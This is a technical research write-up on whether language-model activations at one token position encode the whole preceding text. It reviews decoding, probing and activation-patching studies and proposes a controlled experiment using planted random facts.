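Researchers could use knockout to turn the cache test into a test of a single position. The model would first process the code and the filler normally. The researchers would then choose one filler position and block the question's tokens from attending to the code and to every other filler token after the code. The question's tokens could still attend to the question itself, the chosen position and the text before the code, which includes the first tokens that many models depend on. If the model named the code, the chosen position would have to contain it.

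Such a test would need two controls. In the first, the question's tokens could attend to the code's own position instead of the filler position. If the model also failed here, the blocking would have disrupted it, and a failure at a filler position would be weak evidence that the code was missing there. In the second, the researchers would replace the keys and values at the chosen position with those from a prompt containing a different code, and the model's answer should change to the new code. Repeating the test at many positions would distinguish copied storage from joint storage.

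Success would still not show that the MLP activations carry the code. The model computes keys and values from the residual stream, and attention can write the code there without an MLP. To test the MLP activations in any layer before the last, researchers would have to replace only those at the chosen position with activations from a prompt containing a different code, then let the model compute the keys and values in later layers from the result.

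## Decoding one position into text, and comparing one position with many

In the cache experiments, researchers decided in advance which fact to look for. A decoder that turns a vector into text could also reveal facts they didn't think to look for. But like the inverters that reconstruct prompts, it may fill in details that the vector doesn't contain. Comparing one position with an average over many raises the same doubt about whether a result comes from the activations or from the tool used to read them.

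All the experiments in this section used the residual stream or the block outputs that add up to it. None tested the MLP activations alone.

### Reading the next paragraph from a line break

*Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to recover the paragraph a model was about to write from the model's activations at the preceding blank line. That paragraph isn't part of the prefix, but its subject usually follows from the prompt. If a decoder can name the subject, the activations must carry at least that much information about the earlier text.

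They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to a million texts, such as articles with a given title and list of topics, and saved its activations between paragraphs. They then built two decoders:

- The continuation decoder needs no training. It gives the same model an empty text, with only a start marker and a blank line, and replaces the residual vectors at the blank line with the saved ones. The model then writes up to 128 tokens. It can't attend to the original text, so anything it gets right beyond chance must come from the saved vectors.
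- The SONAR decoder uses a separate model, SONAR, which turns a text into a vector with 1,024 entries and back again. A linear map, trained on 100,000 examples, predicts the SONAR vector of the coming paragraph from the saved activations, and SONAR turns this prediction into text.

Pochinkov and colleagues compared the results with the original paragraphs by measuring the cosine similarity between text embeddings and by having GPT-4o-mini grade how well the subject and details matched. As an upper reference point, they had Llama write the paragraph again with the full context.

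| Method | Cosine similarity | Related subject or closer | Shared details with some supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation decoder | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| SONAR decoder | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Full context | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

With a blank context and no saved vectors, the similarity was 0.20, and only 4% of the paragraphs had a related subject. When the model instead received the first five tokens of the real paragraph, the similarity was 0.50 and 17% of the paragraphs shared details. The saved vectors therefore helped the model about as much as those five tokens did.

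The SONAR decoder usually got the subject right but almost never the details. In one example, the original paragraph describes the 2015 CDI Poetry Conference in Toronto. The SONAR decoder described a "CDF International Conference on Poetry 2019" in Cologne. The continuation decoder also wrote about a conference but left placeholders for the year, location and field. The similar name suggests that the vectors contained some information about the original name, but the year and city look like guesses.

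Wrong details are only weak evidence that the model had lost information from earlier in the text. Llama may not have selected Toronto until it generated the word, and even with the full context it reproduced the details only 79% of the time. A test of memory would have to grade the decoder on details already in the text.

This experiment comes close to testing the MLP activations. The linear map takes the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in the last 12 of the model's 28 layers as input. An MLP's output is n · W_out, so a linear function of the output is also a linear function of the activations n. But the map also uses the attention outputs and gives them similar weight, with an average norm of 3.56 for attention and 3.39 for MLPs. Training a map on the MLP outputs alone would show whether they are enough.

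### When the next subject becomes readable

Pochinkov and colleagues also applied the continuation decoder to the tokens around a blank line, this time in the 42-layer model Gemma 2 9B. They used 20 pairs of paragraphs on unrelated subjects and measured how similar the decoded text was to the second paragraph. The average similarity was 0.12 at tokens before the blank line, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it.

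Similarity to the first subject fell at the same point. In a text about blockchain and then Mayan architecture, similarity to the blockchain paragraph was around 0.5 before the blank line, 0.2 to 0.3 at the line, and 0.1 to 0.2 after it.

In a related experiment, the prompt specified both paragraphs at the outset, one about cleaning a house and the other about kidney disease or monster trucks. If the prompts for the 20 pairs also specified both, the second subject was in the prefix throughout the first paragraph, yet the decoder detected hardly any sign of it there. That would fit the local-storage account.

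Another result suggests the same. When Pochinkov and colleagues replaced a token five places before the real break with a blank line, the similarity to the second paragraph at that position was 0.45. A blank line can apparently prompt the model to bring in the next subject early. But the effect varied widely, and they conclude that a blank line doesn't generally have this effect.

The continuation decoder can only show what the model would write next. The vector after the blank line may still have encoded the blockchain topic in a form that didn't affect the next sentence. Finding it would take a decoder trained to describe the whole vector.

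### Putting a whole vector into words

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) built such a decoder by training two language models together. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single residual vector h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h.

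They report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average vector. The FVE is 0 for a reconstructor that always produces the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction.

Both models started as copies of the model under study. For the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote summaries of texts cut off at random points. The verbaliser learned to produce each summary from the vector at the text's last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the vector from the summary. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models, and from 0.38 to 0.71 for the open model Gemma 3 27B.

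A description with a high FVE determines most of the vector but may still leave out much of the text. A detail from much earlier in the text might account for only a tiny part of the vector's variance, and an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of that variance unexplained. The descriptions were also limited to about 500 tokens, and many of the texts were longer. The method therefore can't confirm that a position holds the whole text, even if it does.

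In the first stage, Claude was instructed to list the four or five features most important for predicting the next tokens, so the verbaliser learned to write descriptions in that form. Their resemblance to selective summaries is therefore not evidence for the selective-summary account. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the first stage introduces unknown biases.

### What the descriptions recover and what they invent

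The descriptions contain information about earlier text. They mention user traits that a reader could infer from the conversation, such as gender or occupation. In five conversations where an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 switched from English to another language, the descriptions referred to that language well before the switch. References to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbaliser wasn't naming languages at random.

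In another test, the system prompt contained a short piece of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of the vector at the closing bracket of that code and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the residual stream at that one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. This suggests that the bracket's position held the rule and that the model used it. (The model's preference for even numbers was itself fragile. It depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.)

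The descriptions can also omit something that the text has just stated. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions at tokens right next to such a statement did not mention the suspicion. If every position held all the features of the text, we would expect these descriptions to mention it, although the verbaliser may have left it out even if the activations held it.

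Other claims in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included a particular chronicle that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims and found that broad statements about the theme were right more often than specific ones about names or quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text.

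The rate of false claims stayed about the same during reinforcement learning even as the FVE rose, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more accurate details. On average, deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference doesn't reliably identify individual errors.

A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several of the text's last ten tokens. This could be because the model stores copies of the same information at several tokens. But broad themes are easier to get right and more likely to recur, so we might learn little about specific facts from this pattern.

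### How much can a decoder guess?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the verbaliser could infer things that the vector doesn't encode. Suppose that every text in a collection mentions one of 64 cities, all equally common, but that texts about Canadian poetry mention only four of them. A decoder with no information names the right city about 1.6% of the time. A decoder that knows only that a text is about Canadian poetry is right 25% of the time. Its uncertainty about the city has fallen from 6 bits to 2, although the vector may contain nothing about the city itself.

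One possible control is to train a decoder on mismatched pairs of vectors and texts. Such a decoder can learn what the texts usually contain, but it can't learn anything from the vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared training on matched and mismatched pairs to choose how strongly to scale the vector they insert into the verbaliser. The difference in loss is an estimate of usable information, as Xu and colleagues define it.

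But mismatching the pairs removes the topic along with everything else. In the example, this control would credit a vector that holds only the topic with 4 bits of information about the city. To find out whether the vector holds the city, the baseline must also know the topic. If Y is the detail, C the topic and X the vector, the relevant quantity is

H_V(Y | C) − H_V(Y | C, X)

where V is again the set of allowed decoders. If X holds only the topic, the result is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. If X also identifies the city, it is 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

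A simpler version of this test works with an already trained decoder. The researcher gives the decoder the vector from another text on the same topic and scores its output against the original text. If the decoder gets as many details right as it did with the original text's vector, it must be generating them from the topic.

Pochinkov and colleagues compared their decoders with baselines given a blank context or the first few tokens of the real paragraph, but not with one given only the topic. The topic could account for nearly all of the SONAR decoder's success, since 76% of its paragraphs had a related subject and only 3% shared details with some supporting facts. The continuation decoder's 15% is more promising, though some of those details may be common to most paragraphs on the same subject.

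### An average of many positions against the best single one

If the MLP activations at one token carry the features of the whole preceding text, combining positions should add little to what a late position already holds. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Wang, Isola and Cheung found that an average over many positions was considerably more informative than any single position.

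Wang and colleagues gave 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia to the open model Qwen3-14B and asked it to imagine each scene. The model wrote 128 tokens per caption, and they collected the last layer's residual vectors at those tokens. If the vectors capture what a caption describes, captions of similar-looking images should have similar vectors. To check this, they used the vision model DINOv2 to turn the images into vectors.

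Let u(i) be the language model's vector for caption i and v(i) the vision model's vector for the matching image. Two tables contain the similarities between all pairs of examples:

K(i, j) = u(i) · u(j) and L(i, j) = v(i) · v(j)

After centring both tables, Wang and colleagues computed

alignment = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ · ⟨L, L⟩)

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is 1 if the two centred tables have the same pattern and about 0 if they are unrelated. The results for the generated tokens were:

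| Vector for each caption | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Average of all 128 tokens | 0.411 |
| Largest value of each entry over the tokens | 0.351 |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.293 |
| Best single token | 0.291 |

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with mathematics problems, difficult science questions and descriptions of proteins. They divided the generated text into thirds, averaged the vectors within each third, and compared the averages with reference vectors. The reference vectors came from correct solutions for the mathematics and science questions, and from the proteins' structures for the protein descriptions. A mixture of the three averages matched the reference vectors better than any single average did.

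The last generated token did especially badly. Wang and colleagues also counted how many of each caption's ten nearest neighbours according to the language model were among its ten nearest according to the images. The overlap was 12.1% for the average over the generated tokens, 6.2% for the last token of the original caption, and 2.9% for the last generated token, even though that token could attend to the whole caption and everything the model had written about it.

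This counts against the whole-prefix account, but the choice of layer may explain some of the result. Without pre-caching, keeping a description of the scene in the last layer would serve little purpose. Wang and colleagues tested other layers only after averaging over the tokens, so their results don't show how well a single position would do in the middle of the network.

Averaging over the prompt's tokens didn't help. The average had an alignment of only 0.184, and late prompt tokens did about as well. So these results give no evidence that earlier positions add anything to a late one in text that the model only reads. Averaging helped only in text the model wrote, where the model may add facts about the scene as it goes along.

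Another experiment suggests that the amount of information at a position depends on what the model is about to do. When Wang and colleagues inserted the phrase "Let me recall what I know" at the start of the model's answer, alignment rose sharply at the phrase's tokens, although the phrase contains no information about the scene. The model may have begun to retrieve facts about the scene there, before it wrote any of them.

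### Two reasons why an average can win

Wang and colleagues conclude that different tokens hold complementary information. But an average can also win when every position holds the same feature.

Suppose that a property y of the text is either +1 or −1, and that each position t contains a copy of it mixed with something specific to the current word:

x(t) = y + e(t)

Let e(t) be drawn independently for each word from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The sign of x(t) at one position then gives the right value of y about 69% of the time. Averaging x(t) over 16 positions reduces the standard deviation to 2/√16 = 0.5, and the sign of the average is right about 98% of the time. In this example of copied storage, the average is more accurate because the word-specific parts cancel out.

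In the earlier example of a text that mentions two cities, suppose that each city is equally likely to be in either of two countries, independently of the other. The first city's position holds a, which is +1 or −1 depending on the country, and the second city's position holds b in the same way. Neither position alone helps determine whether the countries match, so a guess from one position is right 50% of the time. The two positions store the answer jointly, and it can always be read from their average, (a + b)/2, which is +1 or −1 if the countries match and 0 if they don't.

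Removing one position distinguishes the two cases. Accuracy is still about 97% with 15 copies of y instead of 16, but it falls back to 50% without one of the cities.

In a language model, much of e(t) consists of features of the current word rather than random noise. A decoder that recognised these features could subtract them and recover y from a single position. The alignment measure can't do this because it compares whole vectors, so large word-specific components can hide a text-wide feature that a trained probe would easily detect.

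Wang and colleagues tested whether averaging alone explained their result. They added random noise to the averaged vectors, which lowered the alignment, and then repeated the test with captions paired with the wrong images. With these mismatched pairs, the averaged vectors aligned no better than the noisy ones. They concluded that averaging helps only when the vectors already contain meaningful information, so noise reduction alone doesn't explain the result.

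However, we would expect the same result in the copied-storage example. Averaging helps there only because each x(t) contains y, and pairing captions with the wrong images breaks the link between y and the image. Their noise was also equally strong in every direction, whereas the differences between words are not.

They found that averaging vectors from three separate answers to the same prompt also improved alignment, which fits the copied-storage explanation well. The model wrote each answer without access to the others, so it can't have stored a single feature jointly across them. Alignment may have improved because differences between the answers cancelled out, or because each answer described a different part of the scene. If positions within one answer also carried different parts of the scene, that would count against the whole-prefix account. It would be worth checking this by testing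 trained probes on single positions and by removing positions from the average.

### Counting codes instead of training a probe

Computing mutual information directly is infeasible for vectors with hundreds of entries, so *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) first compresses the vectors into codes and estimates it from those.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues worked with an 8-layer transformer trained on web text. One network compressed the residual vectors at 16 neighbouring positions in a layer into one of 1,024 codes. Another compressed the vector that determines the next prediction, which is the last layer's vector at the end of the prefix, into one of 64 codes. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information from the counts. They divided every value by the largest in the same analysis, so a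 score of 0.3 means 30% of that maximum.

The latest 16 positions scored highest, and scores fell for blocks further back. Earlier blocks still shared some information with the final vector, but later positions might have held the same information. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore estimated how much information the 15 positions just before the last one add when the last one is known. They report about 0.3, much less than the score for the whole block, and conclude that most of the information comes from the last position.

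The formula in their appendix doesn't seem to support this reading. Let A stand for the 15 earlier positions, B for the last position in the same layer, and Y for the final vector. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(A; Y | B) = I(A, B; Y) − I(B; Y)

The appendix instead subtracts I(A; Y), which gives I(B; Y | A), the amount the last position adds when the 15 earlier ones are known. If the whole block scored 0.9 and the earlier positions 0.6, the formula would give 0.3 regardless of how much the last position held on its own. A low value would then mean that the earlier positions already share most of the information, which is nearly the opposite conclusion.

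The last layer is a check on these values, because B and Y are the same vector there. A can't add anything once B is known, so the correct value is zero. The paper describes the values as approximately 0.3 and makes no exception for that layer.

The second term is also an approximation. In place of I(A; Y), Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used the information that all 16 positions share with the final vector one token later. The 0.3 is in effect the drop in information between the next prediction and the one after it, so it can't show how much the last position holds compared with its neighbours.

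Even a correct estimate would miss any detail that the compression discards, and having only 64 codes for the final vector limits the mutual information to 6 bits. A code that covers 16 positions probably discards more about each one than a code for a single position. The final vector mainly concerns the next token, so the estimate barely reflects facts that matter only later. Counting can also make unrelated codes look related when most of the 65,536 possible pairs are rare. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues analyse this error and advise using the scores only for comparisons. In tests where they knew the true mutual information, the codes preserved the order of the values.

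### Does each layer have a fixed capacity?

If a position keeps adding features of the text, its vectors should become more varied as the prefix grows. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, measured this variety as entropy. Their autoencoder encodes each residual vector as a string of zeros and ones and reconstructs the vector from it. Training penalises entropy in the string, which favours dropping bits that don't help much with the reconstruction.

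They used 262,144 texts and Llama 3.2 1B, and trained a separate autoencoder for each layer at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. They estimated the entropy by calculating each bit's entropy from how often it was 1 and adding up the results. The total rose with prefix length and then levelled off. Deeper layers had higher totals, which levelled off later.

Cho and colleagues infer that each layer has a fixed bandwidth and that the model discards or distorts whatever exceeds it. If so, a position can't hold all the features of a long text.

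The vector's numerical precision can't be the reason, because at 16 bits per entry it can hold nearly twice as many bits as 1,024 arbitrary tokens take up. Any limit would have to come from how the model uses the vector.

But the estimate may level off because of the autoencoder rather than the model. A word from several hundred tokens back may change the vector only slightly, so the autoencoder can reduce entropy by leaving it out. The total would then stop rising even if the vector still contained the word.

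The bits must also be independent for their sum to be correct. Training discourages correlations between pairs of bits, but larger groups can still depend on each other. In the second process that Shai and colleagues studied, for example, two random bits determine the third. No pair of the three is correlated, so the method would count 3 bits instead of 2. Cho and colleagues' estimator gave the right answer on artificial vectors built from independent bits, but that check doesn't show whether it works when the bits are dependent.

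A sample of 262,144 (2¹⁸) texts can't directly show more than 18 bits of entropy. Any higher estimate relies on the assumption that the bits are independent.

A second experiment is more informative because the entropy fell as the prompts got longer. Cho and colleagues gave the model sentences to classify by sentiment, preceded by varying numbers of solved examples, and measured the entropy at the final colon, where the model has to answer. With more examples, the vectors at the colon were less varied. If the examples differed from prompt to prompt, the entropy should have risen at a position that held the whole prefix. Cho and colleagues suggest that the examples help the model remove information that is useless for the task. The estimator could be wrong about the amounts, but to make a real increase look like a decrease, its error would have to change steadily with the number of examples.

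## An experiment to decide between the accounts

The experiments so far don't show how many separate facts about a text the MLP activations at one position hold. Ordinary text makes this hard to measure, because a decoder that recovers one detail can guess others from it. The experiment proposed here avoids this problem by inserting facts into the text and choosing each one by coin toss, so that nothing else in the text is a clue to it. The experiment varies how many facts there are, how far back they appear, and whether they are useful for predicting later text.

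### The texts

Each text opens with an instruction, followed by 64 short sentences about objects that people packed for a trip. N of these sentences state facts, such as "Anna packed the lamp while Ben watched", and a coin toss decides which name comes first. Each object without a fact gets a neutral sentence of the same length, "Somebody packed the lamp while others watched". N is 1, 4, 16 or 64, but every text has the same length and mentions the same objects. The order of the sentences changes from text to text.

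The researchers then add 32, 256 or 2,048 tokens of filler from unrelated articles, which they choose without looking at the facts. The filler does not mention the people or the objects, because Steele and colleagues found that a mention can be enough to make the model retrieve a fact. The first test token is the full stop at the end of the filler. The second should be a word in the middle of a sentence, because Google DeepMind's results suggest that punctuation carries more information about the wider text than other tokens do.

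The text ends with a question such as "Did Anna pack the lamp?" The researchers should first check that the model answers correctly when it can attend to the whole text. If it can't, a probe's failure would be weak evidence about where the model stores facts.

Both versions of a fact contain the same words, with two names swapped, so the average of the words is the same for both. If the facts were instead "The gate is open" or "The gate is shut", a vector that held only an average of the earlier words would show how many things were open, but not which ones. With 16 such facts, a probe that gave the more common answer for every object would still be right about 60% of the time, and a researcher might mistake this for a faint memory of each fact.

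To vary whether a fact will matter, the instruction for each text lists a different half of the objects and states that the questions will be about only those. Each text with several facts then contains some that matter and some that don't, at similar distances and in the same kind of sentence.

An instruction affects what the model can expect from one text, but not what its training rewarded. A toy task from Rofin and colleagues illustrates why training matters. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half repeats whichever tokens most often followed "A" in the first half. Knowing whether the preceding token is "A" doesn't help with any prediction in the first half, but two-layer transformers still represented this feature there. Probes recovered it much less well in models trained without pre-caching and circuit sharing.

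The experiment therefore needs a second part, with two small models trained from scratch. One is trained on texts with questions about every object, and the other on texts with no questions about half of them. If the second model's activations carry less information about that half than the first model's do, the information held at a position depends on what training rewarded.

### What to record

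At the test token, the researchers record three vectors in every layer: the residual vector m that enters the MLP, the activations n, and the MLP's output n · W_out. If a probe can decode a fact from m but not from n, then n either lacks the fact or encodes it in a form that this probe can't decode.

A fact may also be easier to read after the neurons have processed it. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, saw a similar effect in a small transformer that counts how often a character occurs. They trained a decoder to generate other inputs that give nearly the same vector as a chosen input. When the chosen input had three occurrences, the close matches included inputs with four before the first layer's MLP, but only inputs with three after it.

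This method needs no labels, so it is a useful check on the probes. If texts with the same filler but different facts give nearly the same n, the activations barely respond to the facts.

The researchers also record these vectors at other positions and combine them into two pools. One pool contains the filler positions, including the test token, and the other adds the positions of the packing sentences. Comparing a single position with each pool shows how many more facts the probe gets right when it has the other positions too. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues had to estimate a similar quantity from compressed vectors, but here the researchers can count it directly.

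### What each account predicts

These are the predictions for the MLP activations at the test token. They exclude the last layer because keeping the facts there would be of little use to the model under any of the accounts.

| Measurement | Whole-prefix | Selective-summary | Local-storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total information as N grows | Rises in proportion to N | Rises, then levels off | Stays near zero |
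| Accuracy as distance grows | Stays high | Falls, but more slowly for facts that will matter | Is near 50% soon after the packing sentences |
| Facts that will matter, compared with the others | Equally accurate | More accurate | Both near 50% |
| Adding the other filler positions | Little gain | Some gain | Little gain |
| Adding the packing sentences | Little gain | Large gain, mainly for facts that won't matter | Large gain for all facts |

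It takes several rows to tell the accounts apart. For example, adding the filler positions makes little difference under the whole-prefix account, because the test token already carries the facts. It also makes little difference under the local-storage account, because none of the filler positions carry them.

Limited capacity can't explain a failure to hold 64 facts, because they take up 64 bits and a residual vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 65,536.

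The results may also fit none of the columns. If the probe does badly on each filler position alone but well on all of them together, the facts are either in joint storage or in copies too faint to read one at a time. To find out which, the researchers can remove positions from the pool, as in the example of the two cities.

### Checks on the probe

A good score doesn't always reflect what is in the vector. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model built on an older type of network. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict the tags. They argued that a probe can do well on this control task only by memorising which tag belongs to which word, and defined

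selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 units does nearly as well on random tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that the vectors represent parts of speech.

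Memorising doesn't help a probe on the packing texts, because every text has new coin tosses. The control task is still useful for comparing a probe on one position with a probe on many, because a linear probe on 16 positions has 16 times as many weights and can more easily fit accidental patterns in the training texts.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers give each filler passage a random yes-or-no label and train both probes to predict it, on texts that reuse the same passages. They increase the larger probe's penalty on large weights until both probes predict the labels equally well, then train both on the facts with these penalties.

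*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that random labels don't guarantee that the vector lacks the relevant information. A vector that identifies a word also determines that word's random tag. The same objection applies here, because 16 positions may identify a filler passage better than one does, and the matching procedure would then handicap the larger probe. The researchers should therefore repeat the comparison with equal penalties.

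The design needs five other checks:

- Shuffled labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled its labels among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising the position. Here, researchers would shuffle the labels among texts that mention the object in the same place. Accuracy should fall to 50%, and if it doesn't, information has leaked from the training texts to the test texts.
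- An untrained model. Hewitt and Liang could read parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from a network with random weights, because the vectors still contained the words. If an untrained transformer does as well as the trained one on the packing texts, the result doesn't show that training produced a summary.
- Only the recent tokens. The model processes the last 32 tokens alone, as in Google DeepMind's truncation test, and a new probe tries to read the facts from the result. It should do no better than chance. If it does, the filler contains clues.
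- A position before the facts. *MEMENTO* (2026) planted random digits in a block of text and used a probe to recover them from the keys and values at later positions that could not attend to the block. Accuracy fell with distance but stayed above chance. At a position before the block, it was exactly at chance, as it should be.
- New combinations of facts. With four facts, there are only 16 combinations, and a probe might recognise whole combinations instead of reading each fact. The researchers can train it on texts in which Anna packed an odd number of objects and test it on texts in which she packed an even number. In the training texts, each fact is still balanced and any three of the four are independent. A probe that had learned to work out one fact from the other three would be wrong on every test text.

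### From accuracy to bits

The total information in the first row of the predictions is in bits. Let Y be a balanced fact, which is worth one bit, and let X be the vector. If a probe's guess is right with probability p, then

I(X; Y) ≥ 1 − H(p)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy. To see why, suppose you know the probe's guess. You then only need to know whether the guess is wrong to recover Y, and the uncertainty about that is at most H(p). The guess is a function of X, so someone with the whole vector can't be more uncertain about Y than someone with only the guess.

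Suppose a probe reads 16 facts with 90% accuracy. Each fact contributes 1 − H(0.9) ≈ 0.531 bits, for a total of about 8.5 bits. If the probe instead reads 64 facts with 60% accuracy, each contributes only 0.029 bits, for a total of about 1.9. In both cases, the probe gets 6.4 more facts right than chance, but the first total is more than four times as high because one reliable answer gives much more information than several guesses that are slightly better than chance.

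Adding up the facts is valid because they are independent. Together, N independent balanced facts have an uncertainty of N bits. After someone sees X, the uncertainty about all of them together can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties about each one. So

I(X; Y₁, …, Y_N) ≥ N − Σ H(Y_k | X) ≥ Σ (1 − H(p_k))

where p_k is the accuracy for fact k. If the facts depended on each other, the sum could count the same bit twice. For example, if Anna always packed the lamp and the batteries together, a vector that held one bit would appear to hold two. The texts with only odd or only even numbers are unsuitable for this calculation, because the last fact follows from the others.

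The researchers should calculate the bits for each fact separately and then add them up. Suppose a model perfectly retains the facts about the eight objects on the list and loses those about the other eight. The sum is 8 bits, whereas applying the formula to the average accuracy of 75% gives only 3. Both are valid lower bounds, but the second hides the selection that the experiment is meant to detect.

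The total may understate how much information the vector holds, because a better probe might read more. The vector may also hold information that isn't about any single fact. For example, if it records only whether the same person packed the lamp and the rope, it holds one bit, but a probe for either object is right 50% of the time and the calculation gives zero. A low total is therefore evidence against a readable list of facts at the test token, but it doesn't rule out other information there.

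### How many texts

To tell an accuracy of 60% from 50%, the number of test texts must be at least

n = ((1.96 × √0.25 + 0.84 × √0.24) / 0.1)² ≈ 194

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The figures under the square roots are the variances of a single answer at 50% and 60% accuracy. Several positions in one text don't count as several texts, because they share the same coin tosses.

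This is enough for one fact, one layer and one type of vector. With 64 facts, 32 layers and three types of vector, there are 6,144 tests, and about 300 of them would give a false alarm. Keeping the chance of any false alarm to 5% requires about 700 texts. A single comparison of two probes on separate sets of texts requires about 390 texts in each set, because both accuracies are uncertain.

Small samples also inflate the number of bits. Random variation moves the measured accuracy above or below 50%, and 1 − H(p) is positive either way. On average, this adds about 0.72/n bits per fact. With 100 test texts, 64 facts that the vector doesn't hold would appear to contribute almost half a bit in total.

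A reasonable choice is 2,000 test texts for each combination of N and distance, which gives a standard error of about one percentage point. Training the probes will take many more texts, because a linear probe on n has 14,336 weights in Llama-3.1-8B and can fit any labels if there are fewer training texts than weights.

### Moving one fact

The causal half of the experiment tests whether the model uses the facts. Each fact has two versions of the text, which differ in only one sentence. The full text contains "Anna packed the lamp while Ben watched" (or the reverse), and the neutral text has the neutral sentence about the lamp instead. The researchers run the model on both texts, save the vectors at every position, and build a cache with vectors from one text at some positions and from the other text at the rest. They then run the model on the question with this mixed cache.

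They do this for three sets of positions: the test position alone, the sentence about the lamp alone (the source), and all other positions between the source and the question. They also run each swap in two directions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that these answer different questions. Putting vectors from the full text into the neutral one tests whether a set of positions is sufficient for the answer, and the reverse swap tests whether it is necessary. Together, they distinguish four cases:

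| What the set of positions holds | Added to the neutral text | Removed from the full text |
|---|---|---|
| The only copy of the fact | Right answer | Answer lost |
| One of several copies | Right answer | Little change |
| Part of the fact | No answer | Answer lost |
| Nothing the model uses | No answer | Little change |

If the whole-prefix account is right, the test position should be in the second row, as one of several copies. If the local-storage account is right, the source should be in the first row and the test position in the fourth. If the selective-summary account is right, the test position should be in the second row for objects on the list and in the fourth for many of the others.

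A position may hold the fact even if adding that position to the neutral text doesn't restore the answer. When the question mentions the lamp, attention heads may attend to a position about the lamp rather than to a full stop that contains a summary. The rolling-cache test suggests that some models can use such a full stop when they have no alternative. If a probe can read the fact at the test position but the model can't, the fact is decodable there but the model doesn't use it for this question.

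To test the MLP activations on their own, the researchers take n at the test position from the full text, in every layer except the last, and everything else from the neutral text. The attention outputs at the test position then contain nothing about who packed the lamp. If the model gives the right answer, the information must have come through the MLP activations.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends measuring the answer by the difference between the model's logits, or raw scores, for the right and the wrong token. It also recommends creating the second text by exchanging words instead of adding random noise. When Zhang and Nanda repeated Meng and colleagues' experiments on the recall of facts, the peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with exchanged words.

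### When other positions guide attention

The model may give a wrong answer after a swap at "all other positions" even if those positions don't hold the fact. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, gave Qwen3-8B short prompts that mention a name and then ask for it. They stopped the words around the name, but not the last position, from attending to it. The model often produced a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five kinds of prompt, many answers were wrong altogether.

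The surrounding words seem to matter because they guide attention, not because they hold the name. When He and colleagues restored the last position's original attention to the name in these two kinds of prompt, almost all answers identified the right person again. When they instead let the last position attend to the surrounding words but not the name, almost all were wrong.

In one exception, the model could sometimes recover Einstein's name from the description's vectors when the prompt described him as "a physicist". It recovered the name much less often when the description was the wrong profession or "a human". A position may therefore hold a copy of the fact when its own word is closely related to it, which is another reason to use unrelated filler.

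For the packing texts, the sufficiency test gives the better evidence that other positions hold the fact. The researchers should also record the attention from the question to the source. If removing the fact from the other positions lowers that attention, the source may still hold all the information needed to answer the question.

### Backup copies

When one copy of a fact is removed, other copies can compensate, as some attention heads do. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in GPT-2 Small, where three heads help to choose between two names. The margin between the right and the wrong name is 2.57, and removing the three heads reduces it by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

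Gong and colleagues find such backups by measuring what each head contributes before and after they remove the main group. The same comparison works for positions. The researchers would remove the lamp fact from the test position, once with the source intact and once after removing the fact from the source. If removing the fact from the test position has an effect only in the second case, that position holds a backup copy.

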